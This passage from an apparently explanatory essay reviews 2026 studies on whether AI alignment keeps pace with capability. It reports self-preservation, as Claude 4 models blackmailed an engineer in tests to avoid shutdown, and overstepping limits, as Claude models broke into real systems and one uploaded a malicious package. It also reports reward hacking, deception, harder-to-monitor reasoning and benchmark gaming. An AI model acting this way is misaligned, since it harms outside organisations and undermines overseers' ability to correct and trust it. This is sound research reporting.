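The team also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one fortieth as many examples to reach a similar rate of harmful actions. Qwen3 needed about one sixtieth as many when the examples had no written reasoning, and about one tenth as many when they did. Changing the method can therefore reduce the safety burden by about as much as the largest differences between small and large models in Canale's measurements, although the tests were different.

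With many examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached nearly zero even without the documents, so the test could no longer distinguish the methods. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to tell whether the advantage remains under heavier reasoning training. This part of the study used one training run per condition.

The wording of the specification also mattered. When it contained only rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding many detailed sub-rules lowered this rate to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules lowered it to 2%. Explaining values may therefore help with the problem of incomplete rules that CAPE leaves open, because a model that has learned why a rule exists may handle a case the rule doesn't mention. However, the result comes from one family of scenarios.

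This study also covers only one model size, since both safety models had 32 billion parameters. It varied the amount of training data, and its two models came from different generations.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that appeared in the Claude 4 models during training. When tested on fictional dilemmas, these models and those of other companies sometimes took extreme actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

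A developer who had trained on near-copies of the test and looked only at the test score would have reported the problem as solved. Developers tend to train against the failures they have found, so it is very hard to extrapolate safety scores from one release to the next. The experiments can't show a trend with model size either, because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its Claude models.

### Does a fix found on a small model work on a larger one?

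Developers would save a lot of money if they could find safety methods on cheap models and use them on expensive ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, give the best recent evidence that this can work when the gap between the two is small. They had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to correct ten failures, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and reward hacking. The agents tried to correct these failures in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

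Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and could build on one another's results. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test data, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general ability.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

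share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three tests scores 60%. One that closes 90%, 90% and 1% scores only 20%, although its ordinary average is also about 60%. Using the geometric mean discourages methods that do well on some tests but fail to improve another.

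For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. For each failure, the researchers then applied a selected method to one larger model, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size (4.5 times for deception), and the gain remained. In most cases, the methods also reduced bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor.

The comparison covers only two model sizes for each failure, and the ten failures span several model families, so the pairs of results can't be combined into one curve. The comparison shows that retraining a somewhat larger model with the same method still helps, but not how much training the larger model needs or whether the method would work at a hundred times the size.

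The reported methods were also the best of many, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. The held-out test helped to choose the method for the larger models, so the automated audits are the cleaner evidence. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, their results did not generalise. Kutasov and colleagues found much the same when they trained on cases close to the test.

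In longer runs, agents worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced ten failures at the same time. These runs searched for new methods at each size, so they provide little evidence about whether a method found on a small model would work on models this large.

### Successive models on the same test

OpenAI's trait evaluation compares successive releases on the same set of conversations. Average scores rose from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Openness to correction and the ability to explain one's own thinking remained relative weaknesses. Like other comparisons of releases, this one can't separate the effect of model size from the effects of changes in data and training.

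Even that progress is uneven across failures. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a wide range of alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between pairs of tests, so a model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another. One common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance, which suggests some general tendency to behave well.

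Later models can also be harder to monitor, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, so failure counts may fall partly because tests miss more failures. Anthropic has a similar problem. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Lindsey, who works on methods for examining what happens inside models, is also less optimistic about training. The December 2026 update states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

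Lindsey's statement is a judgement from inside a laboratory, without a failure rate, and it doesn't contradict the experiments. OpenAI's trait training failed to improve nine of 53 evaluations, and the less successful methods in the Anthropic studies had little effect outside their own tests. Published methods are also the ones that worked, while Lindsey's team investigates cases where training has gone wrong. The experiments show that training can generalise well with the right signal, but Lindsey's statement suggests that developers don't yet achieve this dependably.

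### When the test turned out to be real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

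Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, even though a model that believes it is in a simulation hasn't knowingly attacked anyone. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, so knowing about them had not been enough to remove them.

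The number of incidents can't be turned into a useful failure rate. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, and a fourth turned up in transcripts that the scan had missed. A wider search through about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would understate how often models fail when they have the chance, because most of those transcripts offered no chance to break into a real system. Measuring how often a model stops would require counting the runs that had both real access and some sign that it was real.

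Four incidents don't establish whether recklessness changes with capability. An older model might have been just as reckless but unable to complete the attack. The same recklessness can do more damage as models become more skilled.

The cases are also hard to classify as bias or variance. They were accidents because someone had misconfigured the exercise, but the models kept working towards their assigned task rather than behaving at random. Anthropic could classify each case by running the same exercise many times in a properly sealed copy. If the model ignored the warning signs in nearly every run, the failure would be bias, and averaging or retrying would not prevent it.

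### Three views of what comes next

People with access to much the same evidence disagree about how worrying it is. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks alignment is improving along with capability, but not fast enough for the rising stakes. Both can be true. If the rate of serious misbehaviour per task halves while agents take on ten times as many tasks, the number of failures rises fivefold. If each failure also does twice the damage, because the agents have more skill and wider access, total harm rises tenfold. Falling rates on fixed tests are good evidence that alignment is improving. The security incidents support Barak's claim that it isn't improving fast enough, though they can't show how quickly the danger is growing.

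Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*, thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable. Perhaps the strongest support for this is that the automated researchers found working corrections for all ten failures. Each agent cost about $4 per hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 per hour. If AI speeds up the search for corrections as much as it speeds up model development, safety work might keep pace.

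That argument depends on having a reliable score. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly so they could use a test, rather than human judgement, to check whether a correction worked. They note that automated research is more dangerous on tasks where people could misjudge the work and miss its errors.

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, raises a similar concern in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, and would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would, but calls the choice close. Hubinger expects the hard part to begin when models do work that people can no longer check. Training would then reward whatever looks right to the overseer, and the developer would lose the independent means of telling when what looks right is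 wrong.

Hubinger expects good results on current models, so those results are weak evidence against his view. Stronger evidence would come from experiments in which the overseer can't check the work but the experimenter can. For example, researchers could train models of several sizes on programming tasks, with a grader that sees only half of each program's tests, and then score the programs on all the tests. If the gap between the grader's score and the full score widened with model size, that would directly support Hubinger's worry. A narrowing gap would support Leike's optimism with evidence beyond the failures that people already know how to measure.
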